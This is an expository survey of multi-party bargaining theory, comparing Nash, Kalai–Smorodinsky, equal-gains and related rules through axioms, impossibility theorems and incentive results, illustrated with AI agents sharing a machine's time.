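The mildest repair is to assume free disposal, which lets C turn down part of its revenue. The feasible set then includes every combination in which A's and B's payoffs sum to at most 1 and C's is at most 1, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome becomes (½, ½, ½). This outcome is weakly Pareto optimal because no change would make all three parties better off, but C gives up half of its maximum payoff without benefiting A or B. The repair keeps symmetry, scale invariance and restricted monotonicity but loses full Pareto optimality.

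The waste can also be small. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example in which the parties can reach (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), but the rule picks (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). In either case, the contract is hard to defend once the parties have seen it, because C can propose to keep what it was going to throw away and the others have no self-interested reason to refuse.

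Free disposal and lotteries together also guarantee each party a minimum gain under the rule. The parties could draw lots for who gets its best case, which would give each of n parties an expected gain of at least 1/n of its maximum, so the rule never gives any of them less than that fraction. Without lotteries, this minimum is not guaranteed. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) objects that when one party can gain only at a very large loss to the others, the rule imposes that loss on them. In the extreme case, where that party can gain only if the others gain nothing, everybody gets only the default position.

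Another repair is to restrict the problems to which the rule applies. Suppose any party with something to spare can always pass some of it on to all the others, at whatever rate of exchange. Every weakly Pareto optimal outcome is then Pareto optimal, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies all the axioms again. The shared machine problem meets this condition as long as each agent can use every extra hour. The theorem therefore matters most when some parties' benefits cannot be converted into benefits for the rest, as with C's electricity sales.

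*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) keeps Pareto optimality and weakens monotonicity. Its lexicographic rule, often called leximin, also measures gains as fractions of the best possible gains. It first maximizes the smallest fraction, then maximizes the second-smallest among the outcomes that achieve this, and so on. In S the smallest fraction can be at most ½, which requires A and B to have half the period each. C can then have 1 without reducing their shares, so the outcome is (½, ½, 1), with or without free disposal. Network engineers use the same procedure to divide bandwidth and call it max-min fairness.

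In T the lexicographic rule gives everyone ⅔, so C still loses when the solar-powered machine arrives. Imai's monotonicity axiom permits this loss because it protects a party only if the feasible set grows while the combinations of payoffs open to the others stay the same. A and B could not both get their best cases in S, but they can in T, so the axiom does not protect C. With two parties, there is only one other party, and its range of payoffs depends only on its best case, so the axiom reduces to the one Kalai and Smorodinsky used.

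Imai proved that only his rule satisfies this axiom together with Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence for problems with the same ideal point. Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, derived the rule in another way and found that monotonicity becomes much more demanding if it also covers outcomes that leave someone worse off than disagreement. Driesen added weights for parties whose bargaining positions differ.

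The fourth option is to keep monotonicity in full and stop measuring gains against best cases, which leads to the equal-gains rule.

One oddity of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule remains after the first three repairs. Treutlein considers three parties, two of whom have the same goals. If the pair competes with the third party for one resource, the rule gives half to the shared goals and half to the third party's goals, as if there were only two parties. Treutlein thinks this is wrong, because the two would have got more between them if their goals had been distinct. The Nash rule counts the shared goals twice in the product and gives them two thirds of the resource. That looks fairer if the two are separate people, but if they are copies of one software agent, it rewards the owner for entering a second copy.

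### Equal gains

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) proposes a family of rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. The best known is the equal-gains, or egalitarian, rule, which gives every party the same gain over its disagreement payoff and makes that gain as large as is feasible. On the shared machine, a payoff of x for everyone takes x/60 + x/30 + x/20 = x/10 of the period, so the outcome is (10, 10, 10). A gets a sixth of the time, B a third and C half. Limiting A to half the period doesn't change this outcome, because A already uses less than that.

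The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also keeps gains in a ratio, but it recalculates the ratio from each problem's ideal point. This makes the rule scale invariant, but it also means that a change in A's best case can change what B and C receive.

The equal-gains rule satisfies strong monotonicity, which requires that no party lose when the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays the same, even if the parties' best cases change. The rule satisfies this axiom because the old equal gain is still available in the larger set, so the largest equal gain cannot be smaller. The axiom assumes a fixed list of parties, so it does not cover the arrival of a new one. The table compares four rules on two pairs of problems. In each pair, the set on the right contains the one on the left, and S includes free disposal.

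| Rule | Machine, A limited to half | Machine, no limit | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (20, 10, 6⅔) | (20, 10, 6⅔) | (½, ½, 1) | (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (12, 12, 8) | (20, 10, 6⅔) | (½, ½, ½) | (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) |
| Lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky | (12, 12, 8) | (20, 10, 6⅔) | (½, ½, 1) | (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) |
| Equal gains | (10, 10, 10) | (10, 10, 10) | (½, ½, ½) | (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, lifting A's limit lowers B's payoff from 12 to 10 and C's from 8 to 6⅔, although every division of time that was possible before is still possible. Neither version of monotonicity in the two-party theorem prevents this, because A's best case has risen from 30 to 60. B and C would therefore have good reason to oppose lifting the limit. Under the Nash rule they would not care whether it was lifted, but C would oppose the solar-powered machine.

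Kıbrıs proves for two parties that only the equal-gains rule satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, weak Pareto optimality and translation invariance. Translation invariance requires only that the zero points of the utilities not matter. The argument works for any number of parties. With the disagreement payoffs set to zero, let g be the largest equal gain. Free disposal means that the feasible set contains the cube of all payoffs between 0 and g. By symmetry and weak Pareto optimality, the rule must pick (g, …, g) in the cube, so by strong monotonicity everyone gets at least g in the full set. If some party got more than g, we could enlarge the feasible set very slightly, so that an equal gain just above g becomes available and is Pareto optimal. By the same argument, everyone would get at least this new equal gain, and because it is Pareto optimal, nobody could get more. The party that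 had more than g would then lose from the enlargement, which strong monotonicity forbids.

### Why equal gains cost two other axioms

The equal-gains rule violates both scale invariance and full Pareto optimality, and the machine example shows why a rule with strong monotonicity cannot easily keep either. Suppose a contract caps A at half the period and B and C at a quarter each. The caps add up to the whole period, so a Pareto optimal rule gives each agent its cap. The same holds under a second contract that caps B at half and A and C at a quarter each. Removing the caps only adds possible divisions, so under strong monotonicity no agent can then get less than it did under either contract. A and B must each get at least half the period and C at least a quarter, which adds up to one and a quarter periods when only one is available.

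The contradiction remains when weak Pareto optimality replaces the full version, if the rule is still symmetric and scale invariant. Changing units so that every cap equals 1 puts the agents in identical positions, and symmetry and weak Pareto optimality then require that each of them get its cap. The equal-gains rule avoids the contradiction by giving the agents (5, 5, 5) under the first contract and leaving the machine idle for half the period.

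Bigelow and Anbarci (1993) showed in *Non-dictatorial, Pareto-monotonic, cooperative bargaining* that only dictatorial rules are scale invariant, weakly Pareto optimal, individually rational and monotone in a sense they define. Such rules maximise one party's payoff and guarantee the other only its disagreement payoff. It is therefore hard to get both monotonicity and a fair division without comparing the parties' gains.

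Such comparisons are reasonable when the payoffs have a common unit, such as money. Otherwise the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of units. For example, writing A's 60 as 120 would cut A's time under the equal-gains rule from a sixth of the period to an eleventh. Peters (1992) adds in *Monotonicity properties* that strong monotonicity makes sense only if each party keeps the same utility scale in every problem.

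Even with a common unit, the rule can lower the total payoff. It gives the most time to the agent that gains the least per unit of time, which also rewards agents for understating their gains. On the shared machine, the total payoff is 30, compared with about 37 for equal time. The loss is much greater if one agent can gain very little. For example, if C's job needs only a tenth of the period, C can never get more than 2. The rule then gives each agent 2 and leaves the machine idle for 80 per cent of the time.

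Adding options for A and B would not change this outcome as long as C's maximum stayed at 2. Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2019), in *Stagnation proofness in n-agent bargaining problems*, call this the stagnation effect. The outcome stays the same whenever the feasible set grows without changing the ideal point, even though at least one party could gain. They show that a rule can avoid stagnation and still satisfy a restricted form of strong monotonicity.

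A lexicographic version of equal gains would use up the idle time by leaving C at 2 and raising A and B together until the period was full, for payoffs of (18, 18, 2). But if C then found more work for the machine, the outcome would return to (10, 10, 10), and A and B would each lose 8. By the version of the theorem that doesn't assume symmetry, every rule that always uses up such gains must, in some problem, leave somebody worse off when the available outcomes expand.

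### Proportional gains in machine learning

Designers of learning systems face the same choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that maximising the product of several agents' gains and equalising their normalised gains rest on different axioms, so better optimisation cannot determine which to use.

Some applications avoid the three-party problem by grouping the parties. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (2026) treats the choice of a selling procedure as a bargain between the seller and the buyers as a group. Its "KS fairness" condition requires the seller's expected revenue and the buyers' total expected surplus to be the same fraction of each side's ideal. This bargain has only two parties, so the 1975 theorem applies, but the condition does not determine how the buyers divide their surplus among themselves.

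*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to a single prediction model that has to serve several groups of people. The groups are the parties, and a group's payoff rises as the model's errors for that group fall. The disagreement point is the accuracy of a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and a group's best case is the accuracy of the model that suits it best. The method chooses the model that maximises the smallest fraction of possible improvement that any group gets. Some existing methods correspond to other bargaining rules. For instance, maximising the smallest absolute improvement amounts to the equal-gains rule.

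The difference is large when one group is much easier to predict than another. Using the 2018 American Community Survey, Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age could improve predictions for non-white workers about ten times as much as for white workers. Equal absolute improvements would therefore have given white workers almost all of their possible improvement and non-white workers very little of theirs. Minimising the largest shortfall from a group's best case gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement, but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline by 74 per cent of their possible improvement. The proportional rule gave each group 57 per cent of its possible improvement.

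North Dakota was an extreme case, but the two groups often differed in how much they could improve. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of a state, a division by sex or race, and a feature such as age or education. The two groups' possible improvements were within about 25 per cent of each other in only 27 per cent of the combinations, and differed by more than a factor of two in 26 per cent. They also proved that the proportional rule never leaves a group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is one of the models the method can choose.

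For two groups, the rule also guarantees that a richer class of models harms neither group if each group's best case stays the same. For three or more, Han and colleagues use Imai's lexicographic version because of the impossibility theorem. A group is then guaranteed not to be harmed only if the richer class doesn't change which accuracy levels the other groups can jointly reach. All 400 combinations involved two groups. No one has yet found an efficient way to compute the lexicographic outcome for larger numbers of groups.

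## When parties join late or a deal is settled in parts

Every axiom so far compares problems with the same parties and treats each problem as a whole. But during a long-lasting agreement, one agent may finish its job, collect its share and leave, another may ask to join, and the agents may settle different issues at different times. Three further axioms deal with these changes, and none of the rules described so far satisfies all three.

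### When one party collects its share and leaves

Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, imagines a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who can earn a fixed sum by building a house. An arbiter proposes a division of the money, and all three sign. The bricklayer finishes his work, takes his share and leaves. The carpenter then refuses to start work unless he gets more of the remaining money. If the arbiter applies the same rule to the two remaining workers and the money left, and now sides with the carpenter, the painter could not safely have relied on the original contract.

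Suppose a bargaining rule picks payoffs for a group, and some members' payoffs are then fixed at those amounts. The rule is consistent if, when applied to what the other members can still reach among themselves, it gives them the same payoffs as before. The idea goes back to John Harsanyi, who argued in 1959 that an agreement among many parties cannot last if two of them, taken alone, have a reason to redistribute their payoffs.

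The Nash rule is consistent because the fixed payoffs enter the product as constants, so the same agreement still has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is not consistent. When a regulation limits A to half the machine's time, it gives A 20 per cent of the period and B and C 40 per cent each. Suppose C runs its job first and leaves, so that A and B have the remaining 60 per cent to divide. A's best case is still 30, but B's has fallen from 30 to 18. Giving each the same fraction of its best case raises A's share to about 27 per cent of the period and lowers B's to about 33 per cent. A therefore gains by letting C go first and then asking for a new ruling.

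The equal-gains rule also fails, but less harmfully. In Lensberg's example, three parties can get up to 1, 2 and 3 respectively without affecting each other, and the rule gives each party 1. Once the first party has left, the rule gives the other two 2 each, so reopening the deal only recovers a gain that the rule had wasted.

A platform that recalculates shares whenever an agent leaves can therefore use the Nash rule without giving anyone a reason to wait. But consistency applies only if the remaining parties' fallbacks stay the same. If the painter has already bought paint that is useless elsewhere, a breakdown would now leave him worse off than it would have at the start, and even the Nash rule may favour the carpenter in a new negotiation.

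### Lensberg's theorem

Lensberg proved that the Nash rule is the only rule that satisfies consistency, Pareto optimality, scale invariance and anonymity. Anonymity is slightly stronger than symmetry and requires the outcome to depend only on the available payoffs, not on the parties' names.

The main idea of the proof is to add imaginary parties. It starts with a two-party problem, in units where the Nash rule gives each party 1. Then n parties sit in a circle, and any two neighbours can choose an outcome of this problem while everyone else gets 1. The parties can also choose lotteries over these outcomes. All positions in the circle are alike, and no lottery can raise the total above n, so anonymity and Pareto optimality require that everyone get 1. If the payoffs of everyone except one pair of neighbours are fixed at 1, that pair faces the original problem again, so consistency requires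 the rule to pick (1, 1) there too.

Lotteries complicate this because they can give the pair options that the original problem lacked. These extra options shrink as the circle grows. If the frontier of the original problem is straight near (1, 1), a large enough circle eliminates them. Lensberg extends the result from this case to all other problems.

The argument requires an unlimited number of potential parties. With a fixed maximum, other rules also satisfy the four axioms. Lensberg shows that adding continuity, which requires similar problems to have similar outcomes, restores the theorem with as few as three potential parties. Lensberg also shows that it is then enough to check consistency for pairs. Thomson (2020), in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, found that a weaker form of continuity suffices.

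Pareto optimality is almost redundant, because it follows from consistency and the assumption that a party with nobody to bargain with takes the best payoff on offer. If an agreement wasted a gain that one party could have had, fixing everyone else's payoff would leave that party alone with a better option, and consistency would require the rule to give it that option.

Since the theorem doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, Lensberg concludes that the Nash rule depends less on that disputed axiom than people often think. But another theorem in the same work weakens this defence. It shows that a rule that is Pareto optimal, continuous and consistent for pairs must maximise a sum in which each term depends on one party's payoff alone (for the Nash rule, the terms are logarithms). Any rule that always maximises the same quantity satisfies independence, because the best option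 remains best when others are removed. So a critic who rejects independence but accepts Pareto optimality and continuity must also reject consistency.

The sum is useful for large agreements. Lensberg was interested in public bodies, such as electricity companies and universities, that each serve part of the population and try to treat their own clients fairly. If the overall standard is a sum with one term per person, each body can apply the terms for its own clients, and an outcome that is fair overall will pass each body's test. Groups of AI agents under one large contract could divide the work of checking it in the same way.

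Another rule is available to anyone willing to compare the parties' gains. Lensberg replaced scale invariance with a monotonicity axiom, under which a party does not lose when the feasible set expands only in its own direction. The only rule that satisfies the resulting axioms is the lexicographic version of equal gains. It picks (1, 2, 3) in the example with three independent parties, but it is not continuous. Very slightly rounding the edges of that feasible set lowers the outcome to about (1, 1, 1), so a small error in the data can halve one party's payoff.

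### When a newcomer shares the same resources

Population monotonicity requires that no incumbent gain when a newcomer joins and the resources stay the same. Thomson and Lensberg (1989), in *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, defend it as a form of solidarity. Meeting a newcomer's claim that is as legitimate as everyone else's will usually require sacrifices, and it would be unfair for some incumbents to gain while others lose.

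The Nash rule violates this axiom. Suppose two agents divide a budget of 1 between a translation tool and a map. Agent 1 wants only the tool, and agent 2 wants only the map. Each agent's payoff is the share spent on its project, and the Nash rule gives (½, ½). A third agent joins who also wants only the tool and can use it without reducing agent 1's benefit. If the tool gets a share t of the budget, the payoffs are (t, 1 − t, t). The Nash rule maximizes their product, t²(1 − t), which is largest at t = ⅔. Agent 1's payoff therefore rises from ½ to ⅔, while agent 2's falls to ⅓.

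The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (½, ½, ½), because each agent's best case is 1. Both incumbents keep what they had, and the newcomer gets ½.

Under the Nash rule, agent 1 has a reason to recruit allies, and agent 2 to keep them out. If nine agents favour the translation tool and one favours the map, the tool gets 90 per cent of the budget. An owner can therefore profit by entering copies of one agent, so an open platform that uses the Nash rule needs a reliable way to decide who counts as a separate party.

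The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies population monotonicity in every problem with free disposal. Each incumbent reaches its best case when the newcomer gets nothing, so the newcomer's arrival doesn't change the incumbents' best cases. The incumbents alone could already reach any common fraction of their best cases that the enlarged group can reach, so the fraction the rule gives them cannot rise.

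Thomson (1983), in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, proved that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule combines population monotonicity with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, continuity and anonymity. Pareto optimality has to mean the weak form here, because with three or more parties the rule can choose a deal that could be improved for some without hurting the others. The equal-gains rule is also population monotonic, by the same argument with gains in place of fractions, but it is not scale invariant. Lahiri, in *Problems of Fair Division and the Egalitarian Solution*, gives simple proofs of two theorems that single out the equal-gains rule when the number of parties can vary.

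The results of Lensberg and Thomson together show that a rule that is Pareto optimal, anonymous and scale invariant cannot be both consistent and population monotonic. Lensberg's axioms leave only the Nash rule, and the budget example shows that the Nash rule is not population monotonic. Hence no such rule can prevent both A's profitable wait for C to leave and agent 1's profitable invitation to an ally. Consistency matters more if agents often finish and leave but rarely join. In an agreement that anyone may join, population monotonicity is probably the more valuable protection. It applies only to newcomers who bring no resources, though, because incumbents can fairly share in the benefit when a newcomer adds a second machine.

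The budget example also shows a limit of checking agreements in pairs. Suppose the tool's share is 80 per cent, and agents 1 and 2 review their payoffs while agent 3's stays fixed. They cannot move money to the map without hurting agent 3, and moving more to the tool would lower the product of their own payoffs, so 80 per cent is the Nash outcome for this pair. Agents 2 and 3 reach the same conclusion, and agents 1 and 3 both want as much for the tool as agent 2's fixed payoff allows. As a note in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* implies, every share from one half up to nearly the whole budget passes all these checks, although only ⅔ is the Nash outcome for the three agents. AI agents that renegotiate only in pairs could therefore get stuck far from the group's Nash outcome.

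### Settling issues together or apart

Suppose A and B share a machine, and using it for the whole period is worth 40 to each. They can also install an update that requires both agents' consent and is worth 20 to A and 10 to B. If they settle the issues separately, the Nash rule gives (20, 20) for the machine and (20, 10) for the update, or (40, 30) in all. If they negotiate both as a single package, the Nash rule gives B more machine time, so that each agent gets 35. A therefore prefers separate contracts, while B prefers the package. The same dispute arises under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives (40, 30) for separate contracts and about (38.2, 31.8) for the package.

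Super-additivity requires that each party get at least as much from settling two problems together as it would get in total from settling them separately. The combined feasible set contains every sum of one outcome from each problem.

The axiom also removes a reason to delay. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether the agents face the machine problem or the update problem. If they wait, the Nash rule gives them expected payoffs of (20, 15). If they sign a contract today covering both cases, the rule gives them 17½ each, so A would rather wait. Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, looked for a rule under which everyone would prefer to agree at once. They proved that exactly one rule for two parties satisfies super-additivity, Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and a continuity condition.

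Its outcome is the place where two points meet if they start at opposite ends of the frontier and move towards each other. Each point moves so that one party's rate of loss multiplied by the other's rate of gain always equals 1. A straight stretch of frontier along which A's payoff changes by a and B's by b therefore takes time √(ab) to cross. Changing A's units multiplies all these times by the same factor, so the points still meet at the same place.

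Suppose one machine is worth 80 to A and 20 to B, and another is worth 10 to A and 40 to B. The frontier runs from (0, 60), where B has both machines, to (80, 40), where each agent has the machine it values more, and then to (90, 0), where A has both. The first stretch takes √(80 × 20) = 40 units of time and the second takes √(10 × 40) = 20. Half the total time is 30, which is three quarters of the way along the first stretch, so the outcome is (60, 45). Separate contracts for the two machines would have given only (45, 30). In the example with the update, the sloping part of the frontier runs from (20, 50) to (60, 10), and its midpoint is (40, 30), so neither agent loses from the package.

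### Why this fails for three parties

*Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (Perles, 1982) proves that no rule for three parties satisfies the same axioms. According to *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games* (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 1994), the conflict is between super-additivity, Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, so dropping continuity does not help. Perles's proof uses sums of problems with the same form as the shared machine, so the conflict arises even when three agents bargain over several machines that they value differently.

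Giving up any one of the other three axioms makes super-additivity possible in these problems, though each option has a drawback. Without symmetry, a rule can always give the same party its best case and the others nothing. Without Pareto optimality, the parties can draw lots for who gets its best case. Best cases add up when problems are combined, so nobody gains or loses from combining them, but in the example with two machines the agents would expect only (45, 30) when (60, 45) is available. Without scale invariance, the equal-gains rule works, because adding two equal-gain outcomes gives another equal-gain outcome, which the parties can reach in the combined problem.

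If the agents' payoffs are in a common unit such as money, the equal-gains rule is therefore a serious candidate for a contract that they expect to amend often. It also suits deals settled in parts, where each partial agreement becomes the fallback for the next round. All agents gain equally in each round, so the final outcome does not depend on the number of rounds. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* traces this property, called step-by-step negotiation, to Kalai's 1977 paper.

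Calvo and Gutiérrez instead give up super-additivity and keep the process of gradual concessions. In their solution, the parties move from the disagreement point along a path of interim agreements. At each point on the path, a party's best remaining case is the most it could get if the others kept only their interim payoffs, so it falls as those payoffs rise. The parties move in the direction that makes their gains proportional to the falls in their best cases, which amounts to applying the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in infinitely small steps.

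For two parties, the path ends at the Perles–Maschler outcome. For three or more, Calvo and Gutiérrez prove that there is exactly one such path when the frontier is smooth and every point on it is Pareto optimal, and they extend this to frontiers made of flat pieces. The proof doesn't require a convex feasible set, so the procedure also works when the parties cannot use a lottery to choose between deals. But the procedure no longer guarantees that everyone prefers to agree now, which was the purpose of the original rule.

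*A superadditive solution for cephoidal bargaining problems* (Pallaschke and Rosenmüller, 2007) recovers part of that guarantee. It generalises the two-party rule to sums of problems like the shared machine, but the generalised rule is super-additive only for some of those sums. Three or more AI agents that want a Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant rule should therefore agree in advance which issues they will settle together and when. Otherwise, some of them may gain by splitting a package or delaying it.

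## What a rule must know about the parties' preferences

An arbitrator who applies the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule needs to know how each party ranks gambles as well as agreements. The equal-gains rule also requires a common unit for comparing the parties' gains. The arbitrator usually has to ask the parties for this information, and they know that their answers affect what they get.

### Rules that use only rankings

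Suppose the arbitrator knows only which of any two agreements each party prefers. Payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 then carry the same information as 1, 4 and 9, because both lists put the agreements in the same order. A rule is ordinal if it chooses the same agreement after any change to the payoffs that preserves each party's order. This requirement is stronger than scale invariance, which covers only changes of zero point and unit.

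Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that there is no satisfactory ordinal rule for two parties. Safra and Samet sketch his argument in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, and a simple example illustrates it. Suppose A and B divide a machine's time and each agent's payoff equals its share, so the frontier is the line x + y = 1. We can rewrite A's payoff x as x² and B's payoff y as 1 − (1 − y)² without changing the order of either agent's payoffs. Each point (x, 1 − x) on the frontier then becomes (x², 1 − x²), which is on the same line. Equal time, for example, moves from (½, ½) to (¼, ¾). The rewritten problem has the same feasible set and disagreement point as the original, so any rule must pick the same payoffs in both. But an ordinal rule must also pick the same division of time in both, so it can only pick payoffs that the rewriting leaves unchanged. The only such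 points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An ordinal rule for two parties must therefore pick disagreement, give everything to one party, or pick an outcome that the parties cannot reach.

With three parties, a concession by A can go to B or C, and Shapley found an ordinal rule that is Pareto optimal and symmetric. It is called the Shapley–Shubik rule because the economist Martin Shubik first published it. The rule starts by finding a payoff for each party such that any two parties could receive theirs if the third got only its disagreement payoff. On the shared machine, these payoffs are what each agent gets from half the period. The three agents can't all have half, so the rule repeats the step from those payoffs. If one agent has half the period, the other two can have a quarter each, so the second step gives a quarter. The next steps give three eighths and then five sixteenths, and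 the shares converge on a third. Each step depends only on which agreements are on the frontier, so rewriting the payoffs doesn't affect the result.

The same procedure fails for two agents. With n agents, if each agent's share is s at one step, its share at the next is (1 − s)/(n − 1). For two agents this is 1 − s, so the shares alternate between nothing and the whole period and never settle.

For three parties, each step has exactly one solution. If C stays at its starting payoff while A's payoff rises and B's falls along their frontier, the most C could get alongside A falls and the most it could get alongside B rises, so the two amounts are equal at only one point. With four or more parties, there can be several solutions. Safra and Samet proved that at least one always exists. They combine the solutions by taking each party's lowest payoff among them when the starting point is feasible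 and its highest when it is not. Finding the lowest or highest payoff requires only the order of the payoffs, so the rule remains ordinal. It is also symmetric and Pareto optimal for three or more parties.

An ordinal rule uses only each agent's ranking of the outcomes, so it does not penalise caution. Agent C is cautious and values a share c of the machine's time at 20√c, but it still prefers more time to less, so the Shapley–Shubik rule gives it a third of the period. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both give it less.

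No ordinal rule satisfies Nash's axioms of Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives together, according to *Nash bargaining in ordinal environments*. The paper shows that if independence is replaced with a weaker version, only the Shapley–Shubik rule satisfies all three for three agents. Without such an axiom, many ordinal rules are possible. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, constructed infinitely many for three agents, and Samet and Safra (2005), in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, found a continuum of symmetric and Pareto optimal ones. An arbitrator who uses only rankings still needs a lot of information, because finding the Pareto frontier requires each party's ranking of every possible agreement.

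### What a party can gain by lying

The equal-gains rule is the easiest to exploit. If A reports that the whole period is worth 30 to it instead of the true 60, the equal payoff x is found from x/30 + x/30 + x/20 = 1. A's share of the time rises from 1/6 to 2/7, and its true payoff rises from 10 to about 17. B and C each drop from 10 to about 8.6. In general, a report of v gives A a share of 12/(12 + v), so a report of 1 would give it 92 per cent of the period. B and C have the same incentive to understate their values, and each agent can always do better by reporting a still lower value.

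Reporting 30 instead of 60 doesn't change the outcome under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, because both are scale invariant, but false reports about attitudes to risk do. If C, which is cautious, claims that its payoff is proportional to its time, both rules give it a third of the period.

Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, reviews what happens when two parties report their utilities strategically and an arbitrator applies the Nash rule to the reports. If they are dividing a single good and may claim only to be averse or indifferent to risk, each does best to claim indifference, whatever the other reports, and the rule divides the good equally. In one of Gómez's examples, the more cautious party gets a third of everything by being honest and half by claiming the other party's attitude to risk, while the other party does best to stay honest. The more cautious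 party can therefore avoid getting a smaller share by lying, and an arbitrator who expects this could divide the good equally without asking for reports.

Gómez also lets the parties claim to enjoy risk. If their claims together produce a feasible set that is not convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. No report is now best in all circumstances, and there are many equilibria. In the example, the cautious party can end up with anything from a quarter to a half. A party that can commit to its report first can choose the equilibrium it likes best.

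When there are several goods, parties can also lie about which goods they prefer. For two parties and a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that equilibria of the reporting game include the outcomes of a market in which both parties start with equal incomes and trade according to their true preferences. Lying can therefore lead to a reasonable division, although the theorem does not rule out worse equilibria. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of utilities in bargaining*, analysed the game for any number of agents, including cases where they share a public good, and characterised its equilibria when agents report linear utilities.

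### Two parties with private values

Some other rule, or a cleverer procedure of offers and payments, might seem able to draw out the truth and still capture every gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is impossible even for one seller, one buyer and one object. Each trader knows what the object is worth to itself but knows only the probability distribution of the other's value. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

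- the object changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller;
- each trader, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as without a deal;
- no outsider contributes money.

The theorem covers every sequence of offers, because an arbitrator could reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure. The arbitrator would ask the traders to report their preferences, then carry out what traders with those preferences would have done in that equilibrium. Honest reporting would then be an equilibrium.

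Suppose the two traders' values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If every worthwhile trade took place, the joint gain would average 16⅔, counting the cases with no trade as zero. To give both traders a reason to report their values honestly, a procedure that carries out every worthwhile trade must make each trader's expected payoff change with its own value by as much as the joint gain does. On average, each trader then receives the whole joint gain. Their payoffs add up to 33⅓, twice the joint gain, so an outsider would have to contribute 16⅔.

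Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. The traders can reach this result by naming prices at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trading at the midpoint. In equilibrium, sellers with low values ask for more than the object is worth to them, and buyers with high values offer less than it is worth to them. The traders miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 per cent of the possible gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable ones. The strongest language-model traders in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also left some gains unrealised.

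The conclusion depends on the traders' values varying continuously. If the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. But when the theorem's assumptions hold, changing the bargaining rule doesn't help. For example, the theorem also covers an arbitrator who applies the Nash rule to the traders' reports.

### Why unanimous agreement gets harder in larger groups

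Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, examined a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each agent privately knows how much it would gain or lose from a yes, and these values are independent across agents. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that, under very mild further conditions, the probability that the agents agree on an efficient yes goes to zero as their number grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that a yes would be efficient.

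For example, suppose that an update to a shared machine is equally likely to bring each agent a gain of 3 or a loss of 1, and that the agents can pay each other. With two agents, if one gains and the other loses, the one that gains can pay the other 1. An agent that gains then expects 2.5 if it is honest. If it pretends to lose, it collects a payment when the other agent gains, but the agents don't install the update when the other loses, so it expects only 2. Honesty is therefore the better choice, and the agents install the update whenever their total gain is positive.

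With three agents, the same scheme fails. If those who gain split the cost of compensating those who lose, an agent that gains expects 2.25 if it reports honestly and 3 if it pretends to lose. A false report is now less likely to stop the update, because the update goes ahead unless all three report a loss. No other payment scheme can restore the efficient result without outside money. The table gives the highest chance of agreement under any scheme that needs no outside money and in which no agent, given what it knows about its own value, expects to lose.

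| Number of agents | Chance that the total gain is positive | Highest possible chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 88% | 71% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | almost 100% | under 2% |

In a large group, one agent's report hardly affects the decision. An agent that gains from the decision can therefore claim to lose from it with almost no risk of changing it. If every such agent did this, the group would have to compensate everyone, and no agent would be left to pay for it.

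*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) extends the result to agents whose values are correlated with their neighbours' but nearly independent of more distant agents' values. It requires the outcome to depend on what the group reports, not on who reports what, and to converge as the group grows. Under these conditions, the outcome becomes independent of the agents' information, so either nothing changes or some agents have to accept a loss. In earlier theorems, by contrast, even slight correlation lets a designer implement almost any decision by making each agent's payment depend on what others report. Lehrer and Neeman reply that such payments require the designer to know what each agent believes about every other agent, which is unrealistic in large groups.

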